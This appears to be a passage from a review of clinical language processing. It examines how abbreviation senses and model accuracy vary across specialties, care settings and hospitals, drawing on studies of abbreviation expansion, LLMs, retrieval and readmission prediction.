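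When an abbreviation has two senses and one is rare, even a model that is good at telling them apart can be wrong in most of the cases it labels as the rare sense. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* gives the example of "CCS", which can mean a Canadian Cardiovascular Society severity score or cubic centimetres. Fewer than 0.1% of mentions are the score. If a system caught 99% of the scores and mistook 1% of the cubic centimetres for scores, then in a million mentions with 1,000 scores it would find 990 of them and wrongly label 9,990 other mentions as scores, a precision of 9%.

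### Sense rates in Malaysian discharge summaries

In *Deciphering Abbreviations in Malaysian Clinical Notes Using Machine Learning* (Mohd Sulaiman, Bulgiba and colleagues, 2025), eleven medical graduates marked the abbreviations and their meanings in 1,102 discharge summaries, 939 from cardiology and 163 from general medicine. They found 33,824 abbreviations among 243,679 tokens, or about one in seven. The paper gives this share as 19%, apparently because the calculation used only the cardiology tokens as the denominator. Of these abbreviations, 22.6% were ambiguous.

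| Abbreviation | Commonest sense | Other senses |
|---|---|---|
| MR | modified release, of a drug (53.4%) | mitral regurgitation (34.0%), "mister" (12.6%) |
| PR | pulse rate (92.4%) | per rectal (5.9%), pulmonary regurgitation (1.8%) |
| T | tablet (89.7%) | temperature (10.2%), two others (once each) |
| MG | milligram (99.2%) | magnesium (0.8%) |

These shares are specific to this mix of notes. Cardiology supplied 85% of the summaries, so "MR" probably means mitral regurgitation, a leaking heart valve, much more often here than it would in notes from a general ward.

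Overall accuracy can make an expansion system look better than it is. A program that always expands "PR" as "pulse rate" would be right 92% of the time but would miss every case where the abbreviation refers to a rectal examination. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues' best F1 score for "PR" was 0.65, compared with about 0.90 or higher for the other four abbreviations they tested. This is probably because the annotators found only six examples of "PR" meaning pulmonary regurgitation.

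Those tests pooled the two departments, so they don't show how well an expansion model trained in one department works in the other. The detection test does show this for the first step, finding the abbreviations. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues trained a detector on cardiology summaries, using word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent each word based on the words around it) built from 29,895 Malaysian summaries. Its F1 was 0.95 on unseen cardiology summaries and 0.85 on general medicine. They attribute the drop to abbreviations that the detector had not seen before. That fits the fall in recall from 0.96 to 0.91, but precision fell further, from 0.94 to 0.79, so the detector was also mistaking ordinary words for abbreviations more often. A version that used only surface features such as word length, slashes and digits did much worse, with recall falling from 0.67 to 0.11.

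The paper recommends local embeddings over general ones, but its evidence is mixed. The local embeddings were trained on seven million tokens and the general ones on 16 billion. Detection was tested with two classifiers. The local embeddings did better in both departments with a decision tree, but the general ones did better in both with a support vector machine (0.92 against 0.84 in cardiology, and 0.80 against 0.70 in general medicine). For expansion, the paper reports one result per embedding, and the local version was better for four of the five abbreviations.

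### A system trained on altered web pages

Developers have few notes in both abbreviated and spelled-out form, and privacy rules restrict how they can use them. In 2022, Rajkomar and colleagues at Google avoided both problems by making training examples from public web pages about health. Their program replaced terms found in a dictionary of abbreviations with their short forms. "Patients with atrial fibrillation can have chest pain" became "pts with af can have cp", and the original sentence served as the correct answer. Because "patient" is much more common on the web than "posterior tibialis", the program also kept fewer examples of common terms and more of rare ones.

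This rebalancing helps a model learn rare terms, but the resulting rates in the training data don't match those of any actual clinic. In the "MS" example, a model that starts from even odds would put the probability of multiple sclerosis at 75% in both neurology and cardiology. It would be underconfident in neurology and still wrong in cardiology.

The researchers fine-tuned versions of T5, a general text model, ranging from 60 million to 80 billion parameters. The larger versions chose better expansions but left more abbreviations untouched, possibly because half of the web passages already contained abbreviations that the reference answers didn't expand. To correct for this, the researchers fed the model's output back in until it stopped making changes. They then took its next most likely output that did change something, if the model scored that output high enough.

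They tested the largest version on four sets of short passages. Total accuracy is the share of abbreviations that the model both detected and expanded correctly.

| Test passages | Detected | Right expansion, if detected | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 302 that clinicians wrote for the study | 99.1% | 97.9% | 97.0% |
| 21,514 from real notes, University of Minnesota (the CASI set) | 96.8% | 95.1% | 92.1% |
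| 6,544 from Beth Israel Deaconess discharge summaries (MIMIC-III) | 99.5% | 96.1% | 95.7% |
| 2,888 from Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's records | 99.7% | 96.7% | 96.5% |

For the last two sets, the researchers had inserted the abbreviations themselves, so the test covered only terms that the original writers had spelled out. To check how the model handled abbreviations the writers had used themselves, a physician graded 154 from each set and found 95.5% and 97.4% of the expansions correct. Across all four sets, the model was right more than 99% of the time when a detected abbreviation had only one valid expansion, and between 94% and 97% of the time when it had several.

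The comparison with physicians used 30 of the passages written for the study. The model's total accuracy was 97.6%, while three board-certified internists averaged 88.7%, as did three medical students. Most of the gap came from detection: the physicians expanded 92.4% of the abbreviations and got 96.0% of those right, while the model expanded 98.4% and got 99.2% right. The physicians had been told to skip any abbreviation they weren't reasonably confident about, and they sometimes left "cm" unexpanded because they use it every day. Doctors at work also know which ward a note came from, which they can't tell from an isolated passage. The result is therefore weak evidence that the model understands notes better than doctors do.

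People misread shorthand, and patient-safety organisations publish lists of error-prone abbreviations for staff to avoid. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues cite Malaysian figures in which 9 to 12% of physicians had misdiagnosed or wrongly treated patients because they misread an abbreviation. *No BLT*, an essay on acronyms in medical records, takes its title from a progress note. Orthopaedic staff read the phrase as "no bending, lifting or twisting", but most patients would have to guess its meaning.

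### Large language models on public tests

LLMs pick up most of their shorthand from the web. In *Diagnosing our datasets*, Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025) examined how much of it appears there. They chose 100 pieces of jargon from discharge notes in MIMIC-IV, a later release of the Boston records in MIMIC-III, and wrote a question about each that gave very little context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 96% correctly and Llama 3.3 70B answered 83%. Smaller or older general models scored 38% to 73%. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models would probably do better.

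"AVSS" (afebrile, vital signs stable) appears 10,766 times in the discharge notes. Jia and colleagues estimated that it appears with that meaning in only 12 documents in Dolma, a 4.5-terabyte collection of text for training language models. Every model they tested except Claude got the abbreviation wrong. Across the 100 terms, how often a term appeared in the notes had almost no correlation with how often it appeared in Dolma (0.15, which could be chance).

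Training on the hospital's own notes can fill such gaps. MeLLaMA 13B, which was further trained on MIMIC notes, scored 84%, while its base model scored 61%. But the test terms also come from MIMIC, so the gain may not carry over to another hospital's shorthand.

Jia and colleagues also used the CASI passages from Minnesota, on which Llama 3.3 70B scored 76%. They left Claude out because it might have seen the passages in training. The passages also sometimes give the answer away, for example by mentioning an "enterocutaneous fistula" shortly before an "EC fistula". Before testing, they balanced the passages so that the most common expansions did not dominate. That was sensible, because a model can do well on the unbalanced set just by picking the most common expansion, but it also removes information about how often each meaning occurs at the site. A high score on a balanced set therefore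 shows that a model can use context, but not whether it would adjust when moved from the neurology clinic to the cardiology clinic.

### Large language models on local notes

Two studies from 2026 used real local text instead. In *Development and Validation of Human-AI Collaborative Workflow in SNOMED CT Mapping*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) worked with 2,261 entries from forms at Seoul National University Hospital, where clinicians write in Korean, English or a mixture of the two. GPT-4 Turbo translated the Korean and expanded the abbreviations, and a search program then looked for matching codes in SNOMED CT, an international list of clinical terms.

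The median entry was 12 characters long, so the model had almost no context. Lee and colleagues therefore also gave it the department name, an easy way to supply P(sense | site), the probability of each meaning given where the entry was written. With the label "cardiology", the system expands "PCI" as percutaneous coronary intervention, but it may choose a different expansion elsewhere. One of their entries reads "ESKD on NIPD". "NIPD" means a form of overnight dialysis in a kidney clinic, but non-invasive prenatal diagnosis in obstetrics.

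The system's first suggestion was a correct code for 70.1% of entries. Human coders were correct for 83.7% when working alone and 86.8% when they could see the suggestions. These figures measure the whole process from translation to coding, so they don't separately measure how many abbreviations the model expanded correctly or how much the department label helped.

In *Errors in AI-Transformed Patient-Centered Mental Health Documentation Written by Psychiatrists*, Ozkara Menekseoglu, Weibezahl and colleagues (2026) translated 63 real notes from German psychiatric clinics into English and had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite them for patients. The model changed psychotherapy to "physical therapy" and interpreted "n3", a German code for the size of a medicine pack, as three times a day. GPT-3.5 is an old model, and the study sorted errors into types without estimating how common they would be in practice.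 The "n3" mistake is still worrying because a patient could act on it.

### National and mixed-language shorthand

In German pharmacies, "N3" is a package size, but translating the rest of a note into English removes the context that shows the abbreviation is German. Notes can also mix abbreviations from both languages. German doctors may shorten coronary artery disease to "KHK", from the German name, or "CAD", from the English one, and a list built for one language will miss one of the two.

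In the British time notation that Radiopaedia lists, "3/52" means three weeks and "3/12" means three months. An American reader could mistake "3/12" for 12 March, and a British reader could mistake it for 3 December. Jia and colleagues' jargon questions and the CASI passages both come from US hospitals, so a high score on either is not evidence that a model can read this notation.

Developers can handle mixed-language notes well when the task is narrow and they know the site. In *Natural Language Processing for Assessing Quality Indicators in Free-Text Colonoscopy*, Bae, Han and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for processing colonoscopy reports from a screening centre in Seoul, written in Korean, English or both. They built a Korean-English dictionary of terms, synonyms and endoscopy abbreviations from 2,000 of the centre's reports and a textbook. Gastroenterologists reviewed the output, and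 the team revised the rules until it could not improve them further.

On 1,000 other reports from the same centre, the system identified types of polyp with 99 to 100% accuracy and counted precancerous polyps with 98% accuracy. This result supports using a local dictionary where it was developed. Bae and colleagues did not test theirs on reports from another hospital, where doctors might mix the two languages differently.

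### Scratch notes in a children's clinic

Shorthand also varies between colleagues in the same building. Kupferschmidt, O'Doherty and Skorburg (2025), in *Write on Paper, Wrong in Practice*, interviewed 20 clinicians at KidsAbility, a children's rehabilitation centre in Ontario. Ten of them, all occupational therapists, had used each of two LLMs for three weeks to turn their scratch notes from sessions into formal progress notes. One was Microsoft's Copilot, and the other was a small Llama model fine-tuned on thousands of the centre's past progress notes.

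Some therapists wrote their scratch notes in full sentences, others used shorthand or symbols, and some relied on memory alone. Therapists in the centre could often take notes during or just after a session. Those who worked in school classrooms often couldn't, and wrote little more than reminders. Therapists whose notes already suited the tools adapted more easily. Others wrote a second, tidier set of notes just for the model, which used up the time the model was supposed to save. One therapist complained that the output described an "anxious" child as one who "has anxiety", which reads as a diagnosis.

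A gap in the fine-tuned model's training may explain part of this. Therapists don't normally keep their scratch notes, so the developers had to pair real progress notes with artificial scratch notes. The model could learn the style of the centre's finished notes but not how its therapists abbreviate. This can't be the whole explanation, because therapists complained about both models. Kupferschmidt and colleagues collected opinions and did not count errors, so the study can't show how much of the trouble came from shorthand and how much from missing information or awkward software. But it does suggest that a single set of sense rates for a whole site may be too coarse. Where each writer has private symbols, the model would need P(sense | writer), and even that would not recover details the therapist never wrote down.

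### Local dictionaries and retrieved examples

A local dictionary lists the possible senses of an abbreviation at a site. That is enough when the abbreviation has only one local meaning, such as a ward's own abbreviation for a procedure. For "MS", which has several meanings, the model also needs data on how common each sense is, or at least examples of each.

Tang, Verket and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end pipeline for automated heart failure diagnosis with clinical notes using SNOMED-CT*, combined a dictionary with example passages. Their system stores passages containing each possible expansion and picks the expansion whose passages most resemble the new text. They built it to read German notes in Aachen but tested the abbreviation step only on English datasets, with example passages from MIMIC-III. The system reached 96.1% total accuracy on CASI and 64.5% on the 302 passages from Rajkomar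 and colleagues' study.

The second set has more than 380 different abbreviations. MIMIC-III had no example passages for 59 of these and only a few for another 100. The 59 make up about 15% of the abbreviations, so they can account for only part of the errors, and the shortage of examples for others probably explains some of the rest. A hospital that uses another hospital's examples should likewise expect good results on widely used abbreviations and poor results on those the other hospital seldom uses.

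The other remedy is to search past notes for ones similar to each new note and put them in the LLM's instructions as examples. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, tested this with nine LLMs on MEDEC, a public set of clinical texts, some of which contain a deliberate medical error. GPT-4.1's accuracy in judging whether a text contained an error rose from 71.2% with ten random examples to 72.9% with ten similar ones, and its false-alarm rate fell from 24.4% to 21.1%.

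Ahmed and colleagues write that the retrieved examples helped with shorthand such as "SOB", but their scores measure how well medical errors were found and corrected, without separate results for shorthand. The examples all came from exam-style texts, although about a third of the test texts came from real clinical notes. The study therefore gives modest support to choosing similar examples over random ones. It provides little evidence about the value of examples from the hospital's own notes, which a site with unusual abbreviations would want.

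Local examples should help more, because they can show how often a site uses each meaning of an abbreviation as well as what the meanings are. If nine out of ten retrieved cardiology notes use "MS" for mitral stenosis, that is evidence for reading it the same way in a new note. But this works only if someone has recorded what "MS" meant in those notes, because unexplained uses show only that the abbreviation is common.

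Neither remedy can determine what an abbreviation means when the context is ambiguous. In the cardiology example, the correct probability of multiple sclerosis was 25%, so a system with a complete local dictionary and perfect local rates would choose mitral stenosis and be wrong in one such case out of four. *Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025), in which GPT-4 rewrote 1,618 physicians' notes in standard language, also acknowledges that LLMs cannot resolve an abbreviation when the context is unclear or incomplete. Sometimes the answer is elsewhere in the record, for example in a heart scan or a list of drugs. If it isn't, the safer output is the original "MS", perhaps with both meanings beside it.

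A system needs to recognise these cases, and a simple similarity score may not be enough. Tang and colleagues had their system expand an abbreviation only when the new text was similar enough to a stored passage. On the 302 passages, raising the similarity threshold from 0.1 to 0.5 improved the accuracy of the expansions it attempted from 65% to 76%, but the system then detected only 39% of the abbreviations. On CASI, the same change lowered accuracy from 96% to 42%. A threshold that improves accuracy on one set of notes can reduce it on another, so a hospital would have to test the threshold on its own notes.

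The person who types an abbreviation usually knows what it means. Mohd Sulaiman and colleagues describe an earlier prototype that detects abbreviations as a clinician writes and lets the clinician choose from possible meanings. They propose the same approach for Malaysian hospitals. This would help with new notes but would not change existing ones.

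## Models tested on notes from another specialty or care setting

Some abbreviations mean different things in different departments. But a model can lose accuracy in a new department even when the notes contain no new words, because staff there record different information in different kinds of document. Testing a model on several specialties within one hospital makes the effect of specialty easier to isolate than testing it at another hospital, because the record system and local habits stay the same.

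### Cancer, heart and lung sentences from one hospital

In *Quantification of BERT Diagnosis Generalizability Across Medical Specialties Using Semantic Dataset Distance*, Khambete, Su and colleagues (2020) ran such a test on MIMIC-III, the intensive-care records from Boston. They collected 2,955 sentences that named a cancer, heart or lung disease. An annotator labelled each sentence "yes" if the patient had the disease, "no" if they did not, and "maybe" if they might. "No episodes of tachycardia at this time" is a "no", as is any sentence about a relative's disease. They call this task diagnosis sentiment.

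The researchers fine-tuned SciBERT, a small language model pretrained on scientific papers, on sentences from one, two or all three specialties. They trained each version on roughly the same number of sentences and tested it on every combination of specialties. Models trained on a single specialty had a mean AUROC of 0.92 on that specialty, 0.87 on mixtures that included it and 0.83 on other specialties.

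These averages hide a large difference between specialties. The table gives the AUROC for each pair, averaged over the three answers.

| Training sentences | Tested on cancer | Tested on heart | Tested on lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Heart | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Lung | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The models trained on heart or lung disease scored about 20 points below the cancer model on cancer sentences. The cancer model did slightly better than the heart model on heart sentences, and all three models scored within four points of each other on lung sentences. Most of the drop from 0.92 to 0.83 therefore came from the cancer sentences.

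Those sentences also came from a different kind of document. Discharge summaries supplied 68% of the cancer sentences but only 3 to 4% of the heart and lung sentences, most of which came from nursing notes and radiology reports. The cancer test set contained only discharge summaries. Khambete and colleagues mapped notes and sentences by content and found that they grouped more by note type than by specialty. So although the hospital stayed the same, the experiment can't separate the effect of specialty from that of document type. "Specialty" here also refers to the disease rather than the writer, so a nurse's sentence about pneumonia counts as lung medicine.

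Most of the heart model's errors on cancer sentences were in identifying which ones ruled out cancer ("no"). Its AUROC was 0.93 for "maybe" but 0.62 for "no". At a threshold that caught 90% of the "no" sentences, 13% of the sentences it labeled "no" were actually "no", compared with 94% for the cancer model. Discharge summaries often include family history, where a relative's cancer counts as a "no". This may be one reason for the errors, but the researchers did not test it.

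The researchers tested whether similarity between training and test sentences predicts accuracy. They used SciBERT to turn each sentence into a list of 768 numbers, then took the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between training and test sentences. An increase of 0.01 in this distance was associated with a drop in AUROC of about 0.05 for "yes" and 0.08 for "no", but there was no such link for "maybe". Distance accounted for about a third of the variation in the "yes" and "no" scores.

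A hospital could use this distance as a warning of poor transfer without labelling any notes. However, like the similarity scores in the asthma study, it can't show in which direction a model will transfer poorly. The distance between cancer and heart sentences was about 0.25 both ways, yet the cancer model scored 0.89 on heart sentences and the heart model scored 0.76 on cancer sentences.

### Epilepsy notes by specialists and other clinicians

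In *Generalization of finetuned transformer language models to new clinical contexts*, Xie, Terman and colleagues (2023) tested models that they had fine-tuned on 700 notes by epilepsy specialists at the University of Pennsylvania. The models performed three tasks: deciding whether a patient was free of seizures, finding the text that gave the seizure frequency, and finding the text that gave the date of the last seizure. Without further training, the researchers tested them on notes about patients with epilepsy written by other Pennsylvania clinicians and by epilepsy specialists at the University of Michigan.

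| Notes | Seizure freedom unclear from the note | Seizure frequency stated | Loss of agreement with human reviewers on seizure freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania, epilepsy specialists | 8% | 36% | (baseline) |
| Pennsylvania, other neurologists | 20% | 14% | 0.17 |
| Pennsylvania, non-neurologists | 35% | 7% | 0.29 |
| Michigan, epilepsy specialists | 14% | 33% | 0.12 |

The models did worst on notes from their own institution written by clinicians outside neurology. Annotators agreed about as often on the other neurologists' notes as on the specialists' notes, and only slightly less often on the non-neurologists' notes, so unclear writing alone does not explain the drop.

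Overall F1 for seizure frequency was 0.12 higher on non-neurologists' notes than on specialists' notes, but the models were no better at finding the text. The score rose because only 7% of the non-neurologists' notes stated a frequency, and the models were good at recognising when a note did not state one. In both text-finding tasks, when the note did contain an answer, F1 was at least 0.11 lower on non-specialists' notes than on specialists' notes.

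On the Michigan notes, the models found seizure frequency and the date of the last seizure almost as well as on notes from their original institution (0.89 and 0.87 agreement, compared with 0.90 and 0.88). But the researchers first had to change the program that selected the relevant part of each note, because some Michigan notes had no headings for the history of the illness. After the change, only 85% of the selected passages contained all the correct information. One of the researchers judged the Michigan output directly, which may have been more lenient than comparing it with answers marked in advance.

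Xie and colleagues compared the notes that the models got right with those they got wrong, but did not sort the errors by type. They looked separately at the sentence containing the answer and the text around it. An epilepsy specialist might write "focal impaired awareness seizure last Sunday, no convulsion", where another doctor would write only that the patient had a seizure on Sunday. The rest of the specialist's note is mostly about epilepsy, while a cardiologist's soon moves on to the heart. Errors about seizure freedom were linked more closely to unfamiliar surrounding text, and errors in finding text to unfamiliar wording in the answer itself.

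The researchers conclude that the writer's specialty mattered more than the institution. The text-finding results and the large loss on non-neurologists' notes support this. The comparison between other neurologists (0.17) and Michigan specialists (0.12) adds little support, because a five-point difference between two sets of 100 notes could easily be chance. Some of the loss may also come from the mix of answers, because seizure freedom was rarely unclear in the training notes but was unclear in more than a third of the non-neurologists' notes.

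### Assessment forms in different care settings

In another care setting, the text a model needs may be missing or may appear only in a form. *Quality assessment of functional status documentation in EHRs across different healthcare institutions* looked in older people's records for mentions of daily activities such as dressing, bathing and preparing meals. It found about 4.5 mentions per patient at an academic medical centre, 18 in a network of community health systems and 1.5 at a community hospital, where staff used almost no assessment forms in their notes.

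The forms produced three main kinds of text:

- A template for the EHR inserts a sentence saying what the patient can do or needs help with, followed by a list of activities.
- A questionnaire gives a question and an answer, such as "Do you have difficulty dressing or bathing? No".
- A physical therapy template gives entries such as "Bed Mobility Goal: Moderate assistance", which is what the therapist hopes the patient will achieve.

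Keyword matching alone failed on all three. The program's standard method for detecting negation also failed on the questionnaires, because it processed one sentence at a time and the "No" came after the question. On the therapy template, a program has to recognise that "moderate assistance" is a goal, not a finding. A current LLM would probably handle both the questionnaires and the template if it received the whole form rather than single sentences.

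Interviews with seven clinicians at the academic centre showed that physical and occupational therapists wrote most of the text in the notes about daily activities. Nurses recorded their screening in flowsheets, which are separate tables in the EHR. A model that reads only notes would miss the nurses' findings in those tables, however well it understood the language.

A missing mention can also mean different things at different sites. If staff complete a form for every patient, a missing form suggests that nobody did the assessment, but if staff write freely, leaving something out may mean that the patient had no difficulty worth recording. A model trained at the first kind of site could misinterpret notes from the second.

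Forms can also contradict each other. In one document, the questionnaire reported difficulty with dressing or bathing, while a checklist described the patient as independent in both. Such conflicts were uncommon (agreement between the two had an F1 of 0.963), but a model has to choose one answer or report the conflict. The study measured documentation and did not test a model trained at one of the three institutions on notes from another, so it doesn't show how much accuracy such a model would lose.

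Section headings also differ between care settings. *Towards Multidisciplinary Summarization of Hospital Stays* (2026) tests how well models trained on adult intensive-care notes sort sentences from neonatal discharge summaries. The adult notes had 17 categories, which only partly overlapped with the more detailed neonatal ones. A model restricted to the adult categories couldn't correctly label sentences from a section that exists only in neonatal care. The test set has 227 sentences from just three summaries, so it can reveal such mismatches but can't give a reliable estimate of accuracy for neonatal units in general.

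### Searching different kinds of medical text

Many LLM systems search a collection of documents and give the LLM only the passages they find, so the LLM never receives a relevant note that the search misses. The search usually uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers and gives texts with similar meanings similar lists.

*Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Mikkelsen, 2026) tested ten embedding models and two variants on 500 transcribed medical notes, 500 published case reports and 500 notes written by an LLM. Each search had one correct document and scored 1 if that document came first, 1/2 if it came second and so on down to tenth place, and 0 if it came lower. The study covered 294 combinations of model, text, query format and way of dividing the documents, including those that used BM25, a keyword search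 program.

The choice of embedding model explained 40.8% of the variation in average scores across these combinations. The type of text explained 24.6%, and the query format (keywords or ordinary sentences) explained 19.2%. Mikkelsen adds the last two and their interaction to get 49.0% for "context". The model and its interactions total 47.6%.

The query format is a choice made by the user or the software, however, so the figure that bears on differences between notes is the 24.6%. The share for model choice also depends on which models a researcher includes, and this study included some very weak ones. ClinicalBERT, which its developers trained on clinical text, scored only 0.13 on the transcribed notes with keyword queries. A hospital choosing among good models would probably find that the type of text mattered more than these percentages suggest:

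| Search method (keyword queries) | Transcribed notes | Case reports | LLM-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomic-embed-text | 0.77 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| BGE-base | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| GTE-base | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
| OpenAI's small embedding model | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| BM25 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

The four embedding models differed by at most six points on the transcribed notes, but each scored about 30 points lower on the case reports. BM25's score rose on the case reports and was the highest there. Nomic-embed-text scored highest on the transcribed notes, so a team that tested on only one type of document would choose a different model depending on the type. The ranking of models changed less when the queries were ordinary sentences.

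None of these texts came directly from a hospital's records. Case reports are edited for publication, and the LLM-written notes had unusually regular structure. The queries also came from the documents themselves, which favours a program that matches exact words, such as BM25. However, when Mikkelsen repeated the test with less overlap in wording, BM25's score on the case reports fell only from 0.999 to 0.980 with ordinary-sentence queries. The transcribed notes covered 40 specialties, but there are no separate results for each. The study is good evidence that a search model's ranking can change with the genre of text, but only indirect evidence about specialties or hospitals. Mikkelsen expects real records to show larger effects because they are messier, which is plausible but untested.

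### Biased language in obstetric notes and discharge summaries

The same word can be a routine description in one specialty and a criticism of the patient in another. In obstetrics, "difficult" may describe a delivery, while a discharge summary may call the patient "a difficult historian". Landi, Alleva and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language*, tested whether models could tell such uses apart.

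The researchers took 1,015 passages from obstetric notes at Mount Sinai in New York and 275 from discharge summaries across many specialties in MIMIC-IV, the Boston database. Each passage contained one of 55 words that can convey a judgement, such as "angry", "pleasant" or "compliant". Clinicians labelled the passages as stigmatising, privileging (praising the patient, whether or not the praise was justified) or neutral. They then trained models on each set and tested them on both. The table shows F1 scores for GatorTron, a model pretrained on clinical text, and for Llama 3.3 70B, a general LLM that received instructions but no training on either set.

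| Model | Obstetric notes | Discharge summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GatorTron, trained on obstetric notes | 0.96 | 0.66 |
| GatorTron, trained on discharge summaries | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instructions only | 0.78 | 0.60 |

Training on obstetric notes did not transfer well to other notes. The score fell from 0.96 to 0.66, a drop of 31%, although the paper reports it as 44%. When the training and test notes were swapped, the drop was 11%. Landi and colleagues conclude that training on a variety of specialties makes a model more portable, and that specialty matters more than the hospital.

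The scores only weakly support that conclusion. Both GatorTron models scored around 0.7 on unfamiliar notes, so the one trained on discharge summaries dropped less mostly because its score on discharge summaries was lower to begin with. That starting score is also uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 0.91, because the test set was small.

The discharge passages also seem to have been harder. Llama, which had not been trained on either set, scored 18 points lower on them than on the obstetric passages. The way the researchers chose the passages may explain this. They took five discharge passages for each of the 55 words but sampled the obstetric passages at random, so common words dominated the obstetric set and rare words had more weight in the discharge set. If GatorTron was affected in the same way, harder passages would account for more than half of its 30-point drop, rather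 than the change of specialty.

The errors are better evidence that specialty matters. "Angry" was always stigmatising in the obstetric passages but sometimes neutral in the discharge summaries, and the model trained on obstetric notes often misclassified the neutral uses. Many of its other errors were in psychiatric evaluations, which were not in its training data. Landi and colleagues acknowledge that they compared one specialty at one hospital with a mix of specialties at another. Separating the effect of specialty from that of hospital would require obstetric notes from Boston or notes from other specialties at Mount Sinai.

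### Training on several specialties

Adding specialties to the training set improves a model's accuracy on those specialties and does not necessarily reduce it on the ones already covered. In the experiment on cancer, heart and lung sentences, the model trained on all three had an AUROC of 0.97 on cancer, 0.91 on heart and 0.95 on lung. It matched the model trained only on cancer sentences and beat the heart and lung models on their own specialties, although its training set had about a third as many sentences from each specialty as theirs did.

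How much training on two specialties helped with the third depended on which one was left out. A model trained on cancer and lung sentences scored 0.92 on heart sentences, higher than the heart model itself. But a model trained on heart and lung sentences scored only 0.77 on cancer sentences, compared with 0.76 for training on either alone. Its average across all three specialties still rose to 0.86, from about 0.84 for the single-specialty models. Cancer sentences remained its main weakness, probably because few of the heart or lung sentences came from discharge summaries. If so, developers should vary the document types in their training data as well as the specialties.

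*SHIELD* (2026) found a similar limit in models that remove names and other identifying details from notes. Models trained on its varied collection worked well on two other collections for the kinds of detail those collections shared with it. Models built for a single domain had near-perfect recall on their own notes but did not generalize to kinds of detail absent from their training. More varied training makes such gaps less likely, but a model still can't learn a category that none of its training notes contain.

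Larger models may need less variety in their training. *Longitudinal symptom severity tracking in vagus nerve stimulation patients* reports that LLMs trained mainly on notes about COVID-19 and its after-effects also did well on notes about patients with implanted nerve stimulators. Model size and symptom complexity affected accuracy more than the source of the notes did. For suicidal ideation, however, Llama 3.3 70B had a sensitivity of 1.00 on the nerve stimulator notes but 0.80 on another set, where it missed one case in five. A good average over all symptoms would not show those misses.

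## Trained language models moved to other hospitals

Developers usually test a trained model on notes from the hospital that supplied its training data. *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, a systematic review of studies on breast cancer pathology reports, found only one study that validated its model across institutions. Existing tests of transfer usually change other factors along with the hospital, and some don't involve a new hospital.

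### A readmission model at four New York hospitals

ClinicLLM predicts from an admission note whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days of discharge. It is small by current standards, with 109 million parameters, and its developers pretrained it on 7.2 million notes from one New York health system. Rahman, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization in Healthcare AI*, fine-tuned it on 161,773 admission notes from the system's four hospitals and compared its accuracy at each. Because the model had trained on notes from all four, the study shows how evenly it works across hospitals that supplied very different amounts of text. This is an easier test than moving the model to a new hospital.

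One test set was a random tenth of the notes from the training period, which ended in June 2021. The other came from new patients in the following six months. Overall AUROC was 0.769 on the random set and 0.736 on the later patients. The table gives the scores on the later patients, first for the model fine-tuned on all four hospitals' notes and then for three attempts to improve it.

| Hospital | Notes it supplied | All hospitals' notes | Own notes only | Own notes plus similar ones from elsewhere | Separate model for each cluster of similar notes |
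|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102,275 | 0.746 | 0.740 | not tried | 0.700 |
| 2 | 51,545 | 0.730 | 0.732 | not tried | 0.665 |
| 3 | 4,502 | 0.699 | 0.716 | 0.679 | 0.703 |
| 4 | 3,451 | 0.512 | 0.572 | 0.500 | 0.505 |

At Hospital 4 the shared model was barely better than chance on the later test. It had scored 0.709 on the random test, which also used notes from that hospital, so a local style of writing can't be the whole problem. Something may have changed at Hospital 4 in late 2021. The random test may also have been too easy, since it could include patients whose other notes were in the training set. The hospital scores have no confidence intervals, and Hospital 4 supplied only 2% of the training notes, so its later test set was probably small too.

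Accuracy varied about as much between groups of patients. The AUROC was 0.808 for patients aged 18 to 35 and 0.648 for those over 60. It was 0.748 for patients with few other illnesses and 0.581 for those with the most. By insurance, it was 0.764 for patients with private coverage and 0.652 for those with government coverage. The difference between Black and white patients was small (0.717 and 0.727). The lowest AUROC for any racial group, 0.578, was for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients, who had only 704 training notes.

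Older patients supplied almost half the notes, so a shortage of training data can't explain their result. A more likely reason is how AUROC is calculated. Across all ages, the model is scored partly on easy comparisons, such as ranking a frail 80-year-old above a healthy 25-year-old. Among patients over 60, most of those easy comparisons disappear, and the model has to rank patients who are all at fairly high risk. A hospital with older, sicker patients could therefore get a lower AUROC from the same model even if its staff wrote notes the same way as staff elsewhere.

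### Explanations and remedies for ClinicLLM

Rahman and colleagues first tested whether the number of training notes explained the differences between hospitals. They fine-tuned the model on equal numbers of notes from Hospital 1 and Hospital 2. Accuracy rose fastest between 100 and 1,000 notes and more slowly after 10,000. It remained higher for Hospital 1 even with equal numbers of notes, so the amount of data did not explain the whole gap.

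They also measured the notes' perplexity, or how unexpected the wording was given the model's training. For the later patients, the median was 3.07 at Hospital 1, 3.01 at Hospital 2, 2.97 at Hospital 3 and 3.01 at Hospital 4. It was no higher at the hospital with the worst predictions than at the one with the best. This is the study's most direct evidence about language, and it suggests that unfamiliar wording wasn't the cause. It doesn't rule wording out, because a few rare but important terms would hardly change an average over every token. Perplexity also doesn't measure p(y | x), the link between the text and the outcome. Notes at two hospitals can describe the same kind of patient in the same words, yet such patients may return more often to one than the other, for example because the other has better follow-up clinics.

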